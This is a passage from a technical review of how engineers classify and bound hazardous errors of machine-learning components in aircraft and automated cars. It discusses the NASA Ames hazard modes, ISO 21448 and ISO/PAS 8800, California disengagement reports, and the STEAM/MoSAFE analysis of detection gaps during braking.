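The measures in the pattern mostly act before deployment. Some of them also reduce unexpected outputs, because the causes overlap. But developers cannot add a condition to the training data if nobody has thought of it, so Smith and colleagues expect the two unexpected modes to depend more on protection while the system is running. They suggest monitors that check outputs against safety bounds, mechanisms that disengage a hazardous output or the entire component, and a second, different implementation, with an alarm if its output differs from the first's.

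Disengaging a component at the right moment requires some measure of how far to trust it. An earlier paper by Asaadi, Denney and Pai, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, proposed calculating this measure with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that gives an uncertainty along with each estimate. They extended the idea from components to whole systems in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020). Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) noted that the aviation literature contains relatively little on designing a system's architecture for safety, and examined how common aviation designs would work with ML functions.

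A monitor can also miss errors. One that required aircraft to bank right in head-on encounters would have stopped the left turn, but developers who thought of that rule could have included it in training. A separate collision-avoidance program written from the rules of the air could produce a different output from the learned one, even if nobody had predicted this mistake. For unexpected outputs, comparison with an independent program is therefore probably more useful than a list of specific checks.

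*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a more basic limit of monitoring inputs, using several categories of data. Nominal data lie inside the ODD and outliers lie outside it. Novelty data appear to lie inside, but would lie outside if the engineers had described the ODD with at least one more parameter.

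Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a model for take-off whose ODD specifies only altitude and Mach number, which is airspeed relative to the speed of sound. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model can therefore receive a reading that looks nominal but is wrong for the conditions. A monitor that checks readings against the ODD would catch an outlier but miss this reading. Kaakai and colleagues point out that engineers who knew how to detect such data would already have included the missing parameter. The system may still detect the effect if the model's response falls outside its permitted range.

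### Who has to expect it?

Whether an output was expected depends on what somebody knew beforehand, whereas its error is the same whoever measures it, once people agree on the reference value. In the example of the old lane marking, the training data contained no such markings. This looks like dataset shift, one of the two causes that Smith and colleagues associate particularly with unexpected outputs, yet they classify the output as expected. That makes sense if the safety analysts had listed removed markings as a danger and the developers ignored the list. If nobody had listed them, the same output would be unexpected.

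The missed pedestrian raises a different difficulty, because "expected" describes a level of performance more naturally than a single output. Suppose a detector found 95 per cent of pedestrians in validation. Its engineers then expect it to miss about one in 20, but don't know which ones. A single miss at night therefore cannot show whether performance was unexpected. Missing 40 per cent of people in dark clothing would be a surprise, but that is an error rate across a group of outputs.

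This reading also removes an awkwardness in the original definition, which equates expected performance with required output yet allows an expected output to fail its requirement. Engineers can expect a component to fail at the rate they measured, even though the requirement forbids each failure. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, similarly reads expected performance as outputs like those seen in training, validation and calibration, including the erroneous ones. Gupta also thinks the idea of normal operating conditions needs refining before people can use the taxonomy correctly.

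Analysts could refine this by judging expectation against a dated document, such as the validation report or the written ODD. Kaakai and colleagues' categories suit this purpose. In their take-off example, the specified ODD goes up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed during take-off. Mach 0.5 is therefore an outlier under the specification, although it falls within the aircraft's actual operating conditions. The answer still depends on the document, but two analysts can check the same document and agree.

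Whether an output counts as expected can change over time. After the first incident with an old lane marking, the next one is expected. That is reasonable if the distinction is meant to help choose a remedy, since developers can add a condition to the training data once they know about it. The unexpected modes are hard to use in an analysis done before deployment, because an analyst who writes down a specific unexpected output has anticipated it. At that stage, they can still be a reason for adding monitors and backups. Accident investigators, who know both what happened and what the documents contained, can use the modes to classify actual outputs.

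### Was the left turn accurate?

In both of Smith and colleagues' examples of accurate but hazardous outputs, whether the output counts as accurate depends on the reference value. For the lane-keeping function, suppose (again with invented figures) that the car is 0.90 m from the current lane edge and 1.50 m from the old line, and that the component finds the old line and reports 1.50 m. The error is zero if measured against the distance to the old line, but +0.60 m if measured against the distance to the lane edge, which is twice what the requirement in the earlier illustration allows. Smith and colleagues describe the component's job as finding lanes and estimating the distance to their boundaries, so the lane edge is the natural reference and the output is an error.

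In the aircraft example, turning left may be an error even by the component's own reward function. If that function penalises collisions and the other pilot banks right, the turn earns a very poor reward, and the component has repeated an action that worked in other encounters. The turn is optimal only if the reward function omits something important or if the aircraft in the training simulation did not follow the right-hand rule. In the second case, the turn is the best action in the simulation but not in real airspace.

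Smith and colleagues call the turn "otherwise optimal", which fits either account. Some of the causes they propose, such as missing collision geometries, suggest that the component never learned to handle this encounter properly. Another, mistaken assumptions in modelling the environment, fits a flawed simulation better. An analyst classifying the turn as Unexpected and Accurate must therefore specify the simulation as well as the reward function.

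The doubts about these examples do not show that accurate outputs are always safe, since the traffic light in the fire truck crash really was green.

### Later work

Smith and colleagues present their scheme as a guide to thinking about hazards, not an exhaustive list. They say that nobody can generalise about a mode's effects without details of the component, the surrounding system and the operating conditions. They planned to add templates and a library of argument patterns to AdvoCATE, their software for building safety arguments.

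The scheme appears to have been little used. Oak Ridge's publication record shows two citations of Smith and colleagues in Scopus, a database of research literature. Kaakai and colleagues, including Pai, mention the modes as one kind of effect that engineers could analyse for each part of an ODD, but their worked tables use broader terms such as "malfunction" and "incorrect response" and do not assign any of the four modes. They intended their approach for an aviation standard on machine learning, now numbered ED-324/ARP6983. The notice for a 2026 keynote by Kirov, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, describes the standard as still in development.

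The distinction between correctness and safety has lasted better than the names of the four modes. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report that Pai co-authored, sets two conditions for a component to be fit for its purpose. Its contributions to the aircraft's functions must be correct and consistent, and its contributions to safety must be benign. The report covers only neural networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use, so it would exclude a component that learned by trial and error to bank left.

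Pai later worked on a step that the 2020 paper had left open, how to derive limits for a component from a safety target for the system. The example in Pai (2025), *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, is a detector that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. It has 12 images in which to find the sign, and later processing confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The warning therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent, the probability of a failed warning is

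P(at least 7 misses) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12 − *i*), summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches the permitted limit at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 failed warnings in 100,000.

Pai's paper does not use the four modes, and they would be hard to apply here. A single missed image is an error, but whether it contributes to a hazard depends on the other eleven images. The analysis also covers only missed signs, so it leaves out correct detections that contribute to a hazard.

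The assumption of independence is false, as Pai acknowledges, because successive images of the same sign resemble one another. In the extreme case, where the detector finds the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 means that one warning in ten fails, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai defends using the formula to set requirements but rules out using it to verify that the component meets them. For that, testers have to use realistic, correlated sequences of images.

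## Functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448 and AI errors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, mainly classifies causes, whereas the NASA Ames modes classify outputs and treat causes separately. The standard treats an output as a link between a cause and what the car does. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2022), published it to replace a provisional 2019 version and extended it to every level of driving automation. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which a car has when its functional insufficiencies create no unreasonable risk.

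### Gaps in the specification and limits of capability

There are two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, often incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some condition on the road activates it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that has the same effect. Either can belong to the whole vehicle or to one element, such as a camera or a detector.

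| | Insufficiency of specification | Performance insufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole vehicle** | The specification for adaptive cruise control leaves out some conditions, so the car follows too closely. | The car cannot brake hard enough on a wet slope. |
| **One element** | The list of signs for the sign reader omits an uncommon one. | A sensor's range is too short to show an obstacle in time. |

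The two specification gaps and the short sensor range are ISO's examples. The wet slope is an invented example of what ISO calls limited actuation, and it fits the table least well. ISO's scope mentions only specification gaps at the vehicle level, but a note to the definition allows both kinds of insufficiency at that level. One could also assign the slope to an element, the brakes.

In the cruise control example, the radar can measure the distance correctly and the controller can hold the specified distance, but that distance is too short. ISO 21448 therefore covers some hazards that involve only correct outputs, although it does not label them that way.

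Both definitions also depend on whether the shortcoming can have hazardous consequences. A detector that cannot tell a van from a minibus has a limitation, but this is a performance insufficiency only if the confusion can contribute to hazardous behaviour or stop the system from catching a foreseeable misuse. Until engineers establish this, ISO's term for the limitation is a "potential" insufficiency.

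Functional insufficiencies can arise without machine learning. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies ISO 21448 to a conventional planner that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to choose the car's path. The initial operational design domain (ODD) is the German motorway, with no pedestrians or bicycles and with every vehicle driving forwards. Someone walking away from a broken-down car would be outside this ODD, and the planner could then be dangerous even while doing exactly what its specification required. The paper also assumes accurate maps and reliable six-second predictions of other road users, so its analysis excludes weaknesses in perception.

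### From a road sign to a rear-end collision

ISO's example of a triggering condition involves automatic emergency braking. On a highway, the system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. With a bend and a following car added to complete the story, the causal chain looks like this:

| Step | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A condition of the situation that starts the system's reaction | On a bend, a sign appears directly ahead. |
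| Functional insufficiency | The weakness that the condition activates | The classifier confuses such signs with vehicles. |
| Output insufficiency | The element's erroneous output | "Vehicle ahead" |
| Hazardous behaviour | What the whole car does | The car brakes hard on an open road. |
| Hazardous event | The hazard, in a situation where it can cause harm | Another car is close behind. |
| Harm | Injury to people | The second driver cannot stop in time, and the collision injures both drivers. |

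The hazard comes from the hazardous behaviour. ISO counts the following car and its driver's inability to stop as contributing factors, but not as sources of the harm.

Output insufficiencies occur only in elements. A gap in the specification of the whole vehicle leads directly to hazardous behaviour, so the cruise control example has no output insufficiency. An output insufficiency can be harmless unless another element has one at the same time. ISO calls weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination "multiple-point functional insufficiencies".

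Misuse can contribute to harm at two points in the causal chain. Switching on a highway function in a city is direct misuse, which ISO 21448 treats as a possible triggering condition. Falling asleep while supervising the car is indirect misuse, which leaves nobody to correct the hazardous behaviour but does not cause it.

### The border with faults

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 excludes those faults and covers hazards in systems that work as designed.

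A detector may report an empty road when someone is standing on it. If a memory error has altered the model's weights, the cause is a fault and ISO 26262 applies. If the weights are unchanged since training but the model is poor at detecting people in dark clothing, the cause is a performance insufficiency. Burton makes the same distinction, leaving faults in the hardware and software that run a model to the existing functional safety standards.

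ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, meaning faults that developers built in, but it separates the two because they need different countermeasures. For example, an error-correcting code can repair a flipped bit in memory, but it cannot improve a detector that never learned to recognize dark clothing.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann et al., 2024) describes simulations in which an overloaded graphics processor could drop a video frame, and the driving software then missed objects. Nothing had broken, and ISO lists limited calculation performance as an example of performance insufficiency. But if the specification had required the processor to handle every frame, an investigator could equally call the shortfall a design fault.

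The two standards can also lead to different conclusions about the same event. ISO 26262 rates an event by its severity, by how often the situation arises (exposure) and by how hard the event is to control. It labels low combinations of these ratings "QM", for quality management, and sets no special safety requirements for them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) considers a function for hands-off motorway driving. Its perception software wrongly places the car on the motorway when the car is on a similar road nearby. The car offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car steers out of its lane.

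Abbaspour and colleagues rate this event 2 each for severity, exposure and controllability, which makes it QM. An exposure rating one step higher would have put it at the lowest of the four safety levels. Their ISO 21448 analysis uses no exposure rating and calls for an assessment of the remaining risk when severity and controllability are both above zero, as they are here. The component therefore needs further analysis under ISO 21448, even though its QM rating requires no special safety measures. The example doesn't establish that the function is too dangerous, because they assume for illustration that the remaining risk is unacceptable.

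### A horse-drawn carriage missing from the training data

A detector trained without examples of horse-drawn carriages reports an empty road when a carriage is directly ahead. Whether this is a gap in the specification or a performance limit depends on what the developers had written down.

| What the documents contained | Likely cause under ISO 21448 |
|---|---|
| The car must avoid everything on the road, but the detector's list of object classes omits carriages. | Insufficiency of specification in the detector |
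| The detector's list includes carriages, but nobody collected images of them. | Performance insufficiency |
| There is no list, and the training data serve as the specification. | Insufficiency of specification in the detector |

The first row closely resembles ISO's example of an uncommon road sign. An auditor might argue that the omission in the second row is a systematic fault, because the developers failed to follow their own requirement. The third row follows from the National Academies' view that data act as a model's specification, so any class missing from the data is also missing from the specification.

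Often both insufficiencies are present. If engineers respond to the first row by adding "carriage" to the list, they close the specification gap, but a performance insufficiency remains until they collect images of carriages and retrain the detector. They could also write a requirement that doesn't depend on object classes, such as reporting any obstacle above a certain size, and meet it with lidar.

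The output is "empty road" in every row, so nobody can identify the kind of insufficiency from the output alone. The distinction still helps decide who has to act, because repairing one kind starts with the people who write requirements and repairing the other starts with those who collect data. It depends on documents in the same way as Smith and colleagues' distinction between expected and unexpected outputs.

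### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also classifies scenarios, which are sequences of scenes, such as a car approaching a junction while a cyclist crosses. Each scenario is either known or unknown to the developers and either hazardous or not, which gives four areas.

A carriage that nobody thought of belongs to the unknown hazardous area. Once a test driver encounters one, the scenario moves to the known hazardous area. Engineers can then improve the detector or restrict where the car drives, and test whether the scenario is still hazardous. Koopman and Widen describe the method as shrinking the unknown hazardous area until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

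The difficulty is knowing when that point has come. One kind of target that ISO gives as an example is a long test run with no hazardous behaviour. If such behaviour occurs independently at a constant rate of *λ* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *n* kilometres is

P(none) = *e*^(−*λn*).

Abbaspour and colleagues use an example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3 million kilometres without an event, because *e*^(−*λn*) must be at most 0.05, where *λ* is the target rate and *n* is the distance driven. The test driving also has to resemble customers' driving. If engineers change the software during testing, they need to justify counting the distance driven before the change.

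Koopman and Widen criticise the standard for relying on the assumption that developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment, and for concentrating on crashes. San Francisco's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later reported 74. Some robotaxis had stopped because they could not handle a situation safely, and a car that stops for this reason may avoid a crash but still delay a fire engine.

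The four areas classify scenarios rather than outputs. In the fire truck crash, the scenario was hazardous even though the output "green" was correct. An analyst has to go back to the causal chain to find out which component contributed.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), not an international standard. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) quotes its definition of an AI model, which centres on producing inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". The definition covers all machine learning and some older expert systems, but not programs that only apply predefined rules.

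Some of these systems fall outside ISO 21448, which applies where safety depends on situational awareness from complex sensors. ISO's example is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) studies a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and treats ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 as sufficient because the system has no complex sensors.

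ISO/PAS 8800 covers risks from output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. Engineers can therefore analyse an altered weight and a badly trained one within the same framework, even though the guidance on altered weights comes from ISO 26262 and the guidance on badly trained ones comes from ISO 21448.

Clause 6.7 contains the document's concepts of error. It sets out a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes, then classifies errors by their impact on safety in clause 6.7.3, which is about a page long. ISO uses the causal model to derive safety requirements and measures for reducing risk.

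Burton's 2022 model shows how such a chain can work. Analysts treat each insufficiency in the machine-learning model as a failure mode and trace it back to its causes, such as limited knowledge of the possible inputs or a change in the inputs after training, and forward to its effects. Design measures address the causes, while operational measures deal with the remaining errors, for example by suppressing outputs for unfamiliar inputs or checking whether an output is plausible. Burton's paper came out almost three years before ISO/PAS 8800, so it helps explain the reasoning but does not replace ISO's own classes.

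According to Abbaspour and colleagues, safety analysis under ISO/PAS 8800 looks for faults and AI errors that could compromise the AI system's safety requirements. Which errors matter therefore depends on those requirements. In their hands-off driving example, the component that checks whether the car is inside its ODD must, in normal conditions, be right at least 99 per cent of the time and make no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the second limit is much stricter, because the component would make 180,000 classifications in ten hours and the 99 per cent limit alone would permit 1,800 errors.

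Even the stricter limit, one error in ten hours, allows one error per 1,000 km at 100 km/h. To meet a target of one undesired event per million kilometres for the whole car, the driver and the rest of the system would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 such errors from causing an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues propose estimating the overall risk in tests and tightening the component's requirements if that risk is too high.

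*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already made this conversion by breaking down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates and assigning them to the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done so for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. ISO places hazard and risk analysis outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800 and leaves it to the vehicle-level standards, so the criticism fairly describes a gap, but one that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 would have to fill.

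ISO/PAS 8800 also defines a separate life cycle for data, with requirements, design, safety analysis and maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues stress the two-way link between each safety requirement and the corresponding data requirements. In the second row of the carriage table, this link should expose the omission, because "carriage" would appear in the detector's requirements but have no counterpart in the data. It would not help in the first row, because if nobody thought of carriages, the links would be complete without them.

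ISO is revising both documents. It has listed ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), as "to be revised" since 14 October 2025, and it began a study of a working draft for the new edition on 3 July 2026. ISO gave ISO/PAS 8800 the same status on 10 February 2026. A planned series of full standards will keep the number 8800, and ISO registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026.

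ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements. The scope of Part 1 attributes undesired behaviour to "AI errors", whereas the 2024 document lists three sources. Part 1 has yet to supply its definitions, so it is not yet clear whether the new term will cover all three. DIN, the German standards institute, also lists two supporting reports begun on 2 June 2026, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*.

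### Disengagements in California

Fu and colleagues, most of them at the chip maker NXP, estimated how common functional insufficiencies are on real roads. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes yearly reports in which companies testing automated cars list each disengagement, meaning each time automated driving ended and a person took control. Fu and colleagues sorted more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 by cause. Functional insufficiencies caused five times as many disengagements as faults did.

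In one road-test video, a car is turning right at a T-junction. Its camera software correctly detects and tracks a pedestrian but does not predict that the pedestrian will cross. The car doesn't slow down, and the driver takes over. Every part is working as built, so this is a functional insufficiency.

The ratio supports the idea behind ISO 21448 that many problems in automated driving involve no fault, but it is less precise than it looks. Companies write the reports themselves, and Fu and colleagues found that the reports were often ambiguous because companies give different amounts of detail. A disengagement counted as a fault only if the company clearly reported one, so a software bug described vaguely as a late reaction could be missed.

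Disengagement reports also cannot show how dangerous a situation was. A careful driver may take over early from a car that would have handled the situation, and a hazardous output that nobody notices leads to no disengagement to report. An analyst needs the requirements and the training data to tell a specification gap from a performance insufficiency, and a brief description rarely contains this information.

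Partly for this reason, Fu and colleagues classified output insufficiencies instead of their causes. They watched 32 public videos of road tests, a little over ten hours of footage, covering nine brands of driving system. Many showed the car's internal display next to the road, so an observer could spot a traffic light that was missing from the display. From the videos, they defined 16 types of output insufficiency in four categories.

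| Category | Types | Example | Usual standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 8 | The car misses an object or reports one that isn't there. | What is really there |
| Traffic rule | 2 | The car misreads a sign or ignores a right of way. | Traffic law |
| Motion plan | 3 | The planned path is unsafe or keeps changing. | Human intuition |
| ODD | 3 | The car misjudges the weather or the type of road. | What is really there |

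World-model and motion-plan problems were the most common in both the videos and the California reports. The last column matters when comparing these counts because two people can check whether a traffic light exists, but they may disagree about whether a path is counter-intuitive, as annotators did about safe driving in earlier studies.

The videos contained 71 scenarios with an output insufficiency. Fu and colleagues judged 62 of them, or 87 per cent, to be safety-critical, meaning that a collision or hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or if others on the road had behaved differently. By including the other nine, they use "output insufficiency" more loosely than ISO, whose definition requires a contribution to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to catch misuse. Some of those nine may contain only output errors that are harmless under that definition.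 They also inferred that there was no fault when the display showed no warning, so they would have counted an undetected fault as an insufficiency.

### Three driving systems at one crossroads

Fu and colleagues compared Baidu's Apollo, Autoware.Auto and Comma.ai's openpilot in a simulator. A script drove the car straight across a junction in clear weather with every light green. Ten versions of this scenario had random crossing traffic, and one had a car in front turning left. The systems received the simulated sensor data one after another but did not control the car, so the traffic was the same for all three.

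Fu and colleagues found 42 output insufficiencies, of which 23 were missed objects. Apollo had 9 in total, Autoware.Auto 9 and openpilot 24. These totals are a poor way to rank the systems because the junction suited Apollo, which is meant for city streets, whereas the version of Autoware.Auto was for parking and openpilot is for highways. They partly allowed for this, for instance by ignoring objects outside openpilot's camera view. Only Apollo displayed predictions of where others would go, so they could find wrong predictions only in Apollo, which had four. Apollo also relied on lidar alone to detect objects in this setup.

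Sometimes one system made an error and the other did not. In one run, a cyclist rode quickly across the car's path. Apollo detected the bicycle only after it had crossed, while Autoware.Auto detected it as soon as it reached the junction. In another run, Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle in front, while Autoware.Auto estimated it correctly. Because the script was driving, these runs show that Apollo's outputs were wrong, but not how it would have responded to the cyclist if it had been steering.

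## Wrong outputs that reach the system's behaviour

A late detection like Apollo's can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on when the miss happens and how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima designed the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) to add the size and timing of errors to ISO 21448's causal chain. Their companion method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), calculates which errors a given car can tolerate in a given scenario.

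### Errors over time

In STEAM, an error sequence is the series of errors a component makes over time. A sequence is hazardous if it leads to hazardous behaviour by the car. A hazardous error pattern defines a class of such sequences by how large, long or frequent the errors must be. For example, "the detector misses the car ahead for at least two seconds in total during the approach" covers both one long gap and twenty short ones. A hazardous behaviour pattern similarly defines a class of hazardous behaviours by the car, such as not braking for two seconds when it should.

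The idea developed from *The missing link* (2021), which called perception errors of this kind "hazardous misperceptions". In its example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, and the hazardous sequences are those that make the car start turning when an oncoming vehicle is too close to stop.

STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the system's input and whether they affect the harm that hazardous behaviour can do. An obstacle in the lane affects both. Its colour affects only the camera image, and the road's friction affects only the harm. Analysts can therefore first work out which behaviour is dangerous, using a simple model that leaves out colour and lighting, and then add those conditions when they study the detector.

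### Braking for a stopped car

In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stopped vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. The driving policy is to stop 5 metres behind it by braking gently at 1 m/s², which takes 15 seconds. At every moment the policy recalculates the braking it needs:

*a* = *v*² / (2(*d* − 5)),

where *v* is the car's speed and *d* is the distance to the stopped vehicle. The brakes can deliver at most 8 m/s². The hazardous behaviour is an interruption in braking, during which the car acts as if the road were empty and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s.

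An interruption at the start of the approach does little harm. After two seconds without braking, the car has used up 30 metres and needs to brake at about 1.4 m/s² instead of 1. Near the end there is much less room. Suppose a gap of *τ* seconds begins when the car has slowed to a speed *u*. The stopped vehicle is then *u*²/2 + 5 metres away. The car covers *uτ* + *τ*²/2 metres during the gap, reaches a speed of *u* + *τ*, and needs another (*u* + *τ*)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the other vehicle if

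*u*²/2 + 5 = *uτ* + *τ*²/2 + (*u* + *τ*)²/16.

The shortest gap that satisfies this equation is 1.97 seconds, the figure Czarnecki and Kuwajima give. It begins when the car has nearly finished braking and is travelling at about 2.5 m/s, 8 metres from the stopped vehicle.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide the approach into 150 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the interruptions take up fewer than 19 steps in total, they cannot cause a crash in this model, however they are arranged. Longer interruptions can cause increasingly severe crashes, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima rate on ISO 26262's scale from S0 (lowest) to S3.

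| Worst possible severity | Impact speed | Total time without braking |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97–2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3–7.8 m/s | 2.29–2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8–10.3 m/s | 2.76–3.57 s |
| S3 | 10.3–15 m/s | 3.57–7.83 s |

The times assume the worst timing, so an interruption of 2.5 seconds could also cause a milder crash or none. The boundary between S2 and S3 looks about 0.2 seconds too high, because under the model's assumptions an interruption of 3.37 seconds that begins at 6.9 m/s already produces an impact at 10.3 m/s. But the severity ratings are cautious, because they treat the whole impact speed as the change in the striking car's speed. If both vehicles have the same mass, the real change is about half that.

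A single gap can do as much damage as two gaps that last longer in total. In one example, gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds, 4 seconds in total, lead to a collision at 6 m/s, the same impact speed as a single gap of 2.39 seconds. The first of the two gaps comes while the car still has plenty of room, so the policy compensates by braking at 2 m/s² before the second begins. The single gap starts when the car is 11.5 metres away and lasts until the collision, so the car cannot recover.

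Czarnecki and Kuwajima state as a theorem that a single gap can always replace several and cause a faster impact, but they omit the proof. The theorem lets them describe the dangerous sequences by their total duration alone. The resulting patterns contain every sequence that leads to a crash of the given severity, and many harmless ones.

### Braking too little or too much

A car that brakes less than it should is often safer than one that briefly stops braking. If the car in the example always applies 14 per cent less braking than the policy calculates, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. If it applies half the calculated braking, it overshoots by less than 2 metres, which leaves 3 metres to the stopped vehicle. The policy commands harder braking as the car gets closer, which compensates for most of the earlier shortfall.

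Required braking depends on the square of the speed, so the car would brake half as hard as it should if it underestimated its own speed by 29 per cent. Overestimating the distance to the stopped vehicle also delays braking. Errors in the opposite direction make the car brake too hard, and a vehicle following closely behind could then hit it.

The pattern of errors that matters also varies with the manoeuvre. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a junction where the car has to give way. In some, the useful limit was on consecutive errors, or on consecutive errors at the start of the scenario, rather than on the total number of errors.

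### Working backwards to the detector

The limit of 19 steps applies to the car's braking, but the detector's developers need a limit on its misses. MoSAFE derives one by adapting the weakest precondition, a concept from program verification. For a given hazardous pattern in a component's output, the adapted version is the largest set of input error sequences that would all produce that pattern. The analysis starts with the driving policy and works back through the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, to the detector.

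The policy does not brake when the tracker reports no vehicle ahead, so 19 steps without a tracked vehicle produce 19 steps without braking. The tracker is harder to analyse than the policy because it keeps reporting a vehicle for a few frames after the detector loses it. Listing exactly which detector errors get through would be complicated, but the tracker in this model can only remove misses, so a hazardous sequence must contain at least 19 misses in 150 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use "19 or more misses" as the hazardous error pattern, even though the tracker would make some of these sequences harmless. Any limit on how often this pattern occurs also limits how often missed detections lead to a dangerous interruption in braking.

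The backward reasoning stops at the detector, since nobody can write down which camera images make a neural network miss a car 19 times. Instead, testers divide the operating conditions into groups by weather, type of vehicle and so on, and measure how often the pattern occurs in each. The rate of hazardous approaches is then

*λ* = Σ *P*(pattern | conditions *j*) × *λ*ⱼ,

where *λ*ⱼ is how often the car meets conditions *j*, for example per kilometre driven. To be cautious, the safety argument can treat every such approach as a crash. Because testers count whole patterns, they do not need Pai's assumption that successive misses are independent. They do need recordings of many complete approaches, and the measured rates hold only if those recordings resemble real driving.

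Czarnecki and Kuwajima question ISO 21448's requirement that engineers identify triggering conditions. A detector may miss a car because of image noise or something in the background, and it may be impossible to change only that feature to confirm the cause. They argue that a low enough error rate in every group of conditions can establish safety without an explanation for each miss. Knowing the cause would still help engineers repair the detector.

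The method requires components that exchange information people can interpret, such as a distance or a list of objects. It does not work for systems built mainly from neural networks that pass each other uninterpretable internal data, because an engineer cannot say what would count as an error in that data.

### Testing the limit in simulation

To check the analysis, Czarnecki and Kuwajima deleted detections from a complete driving system, WISE-ADS, while it drove a simulated car toward a stopped vehicle. They first adjusted their model to match the system's braking, delays and tracker. The adjusted model predicted that the car could tolerate 16 missed frames, including 9 that the tracker would cover.

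They then ran the simulation 100 times for each of five longer gaps, placing each gap where the model predicted it would be most dangerous. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17 per cent of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The prediction of 16 was therefore conservative, mainly because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the gap, which it did not. Czarnecki and Kuwajima set the final limit for this car at 24 or more misses in 56 frames, which is the time the car normally takes to stop.

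The sharp rise between 23 and 27 frames suggests that the model describes the hazard well, but the final limit has less margin than the prediction. None of the 100 runs at 23 frames ended in a collision, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The simulation also tested only unbroken gaps, so it relies on scattered misses being less dangerous, as the model predicts. The advantage of having the model is that fewer runs are needed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on a desktop computer, and Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that searching random error sequences would have taken orders of magnitude more runs.

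### Weighting errors by danger

Safety-weighted metrics are rougher than MoSAFE but do not require a separate model of each scenario. They weight a detector's errors on recorded or simulated driving by how dangerous each error seems.

An early example is the metric of Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, first published at a conference in 2020. It combines a detection score *S*_D and a tracking score *S*_T:

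*S* = *w*_D *S*_D + *w*_T *S*_T,

where the weights add up to 1. Both scores start from ordinary measures of accuracy. Late detections lower them, and so does missing any object that could be involved in a collision. The penalty depends on the worst collision that could follow. A likely fatality multiplies the score by 0, a serious injury by 0.5 and a minor injury by 0.75.

Volk and colleagues tested the metric on KITTI and on three virtual scenarios. In one KITTI scene, a detector found five of nine objects and reported no phantoms, so its precision was 100 per cent. Its safety score was 0 because one of the missed objects was a cyclist on a possible collision course. On a virtual motorway, the detector RRC found 4 per cent of objects, compared with 23 per cent for YOLOv3, but scored higher on safety (0.19 against 0.14) because it found more of the relevant ones. A drawback of multiplying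 by 0 is that a detector that misses only the cyclist gets the same score for that frame as one that misses everything.

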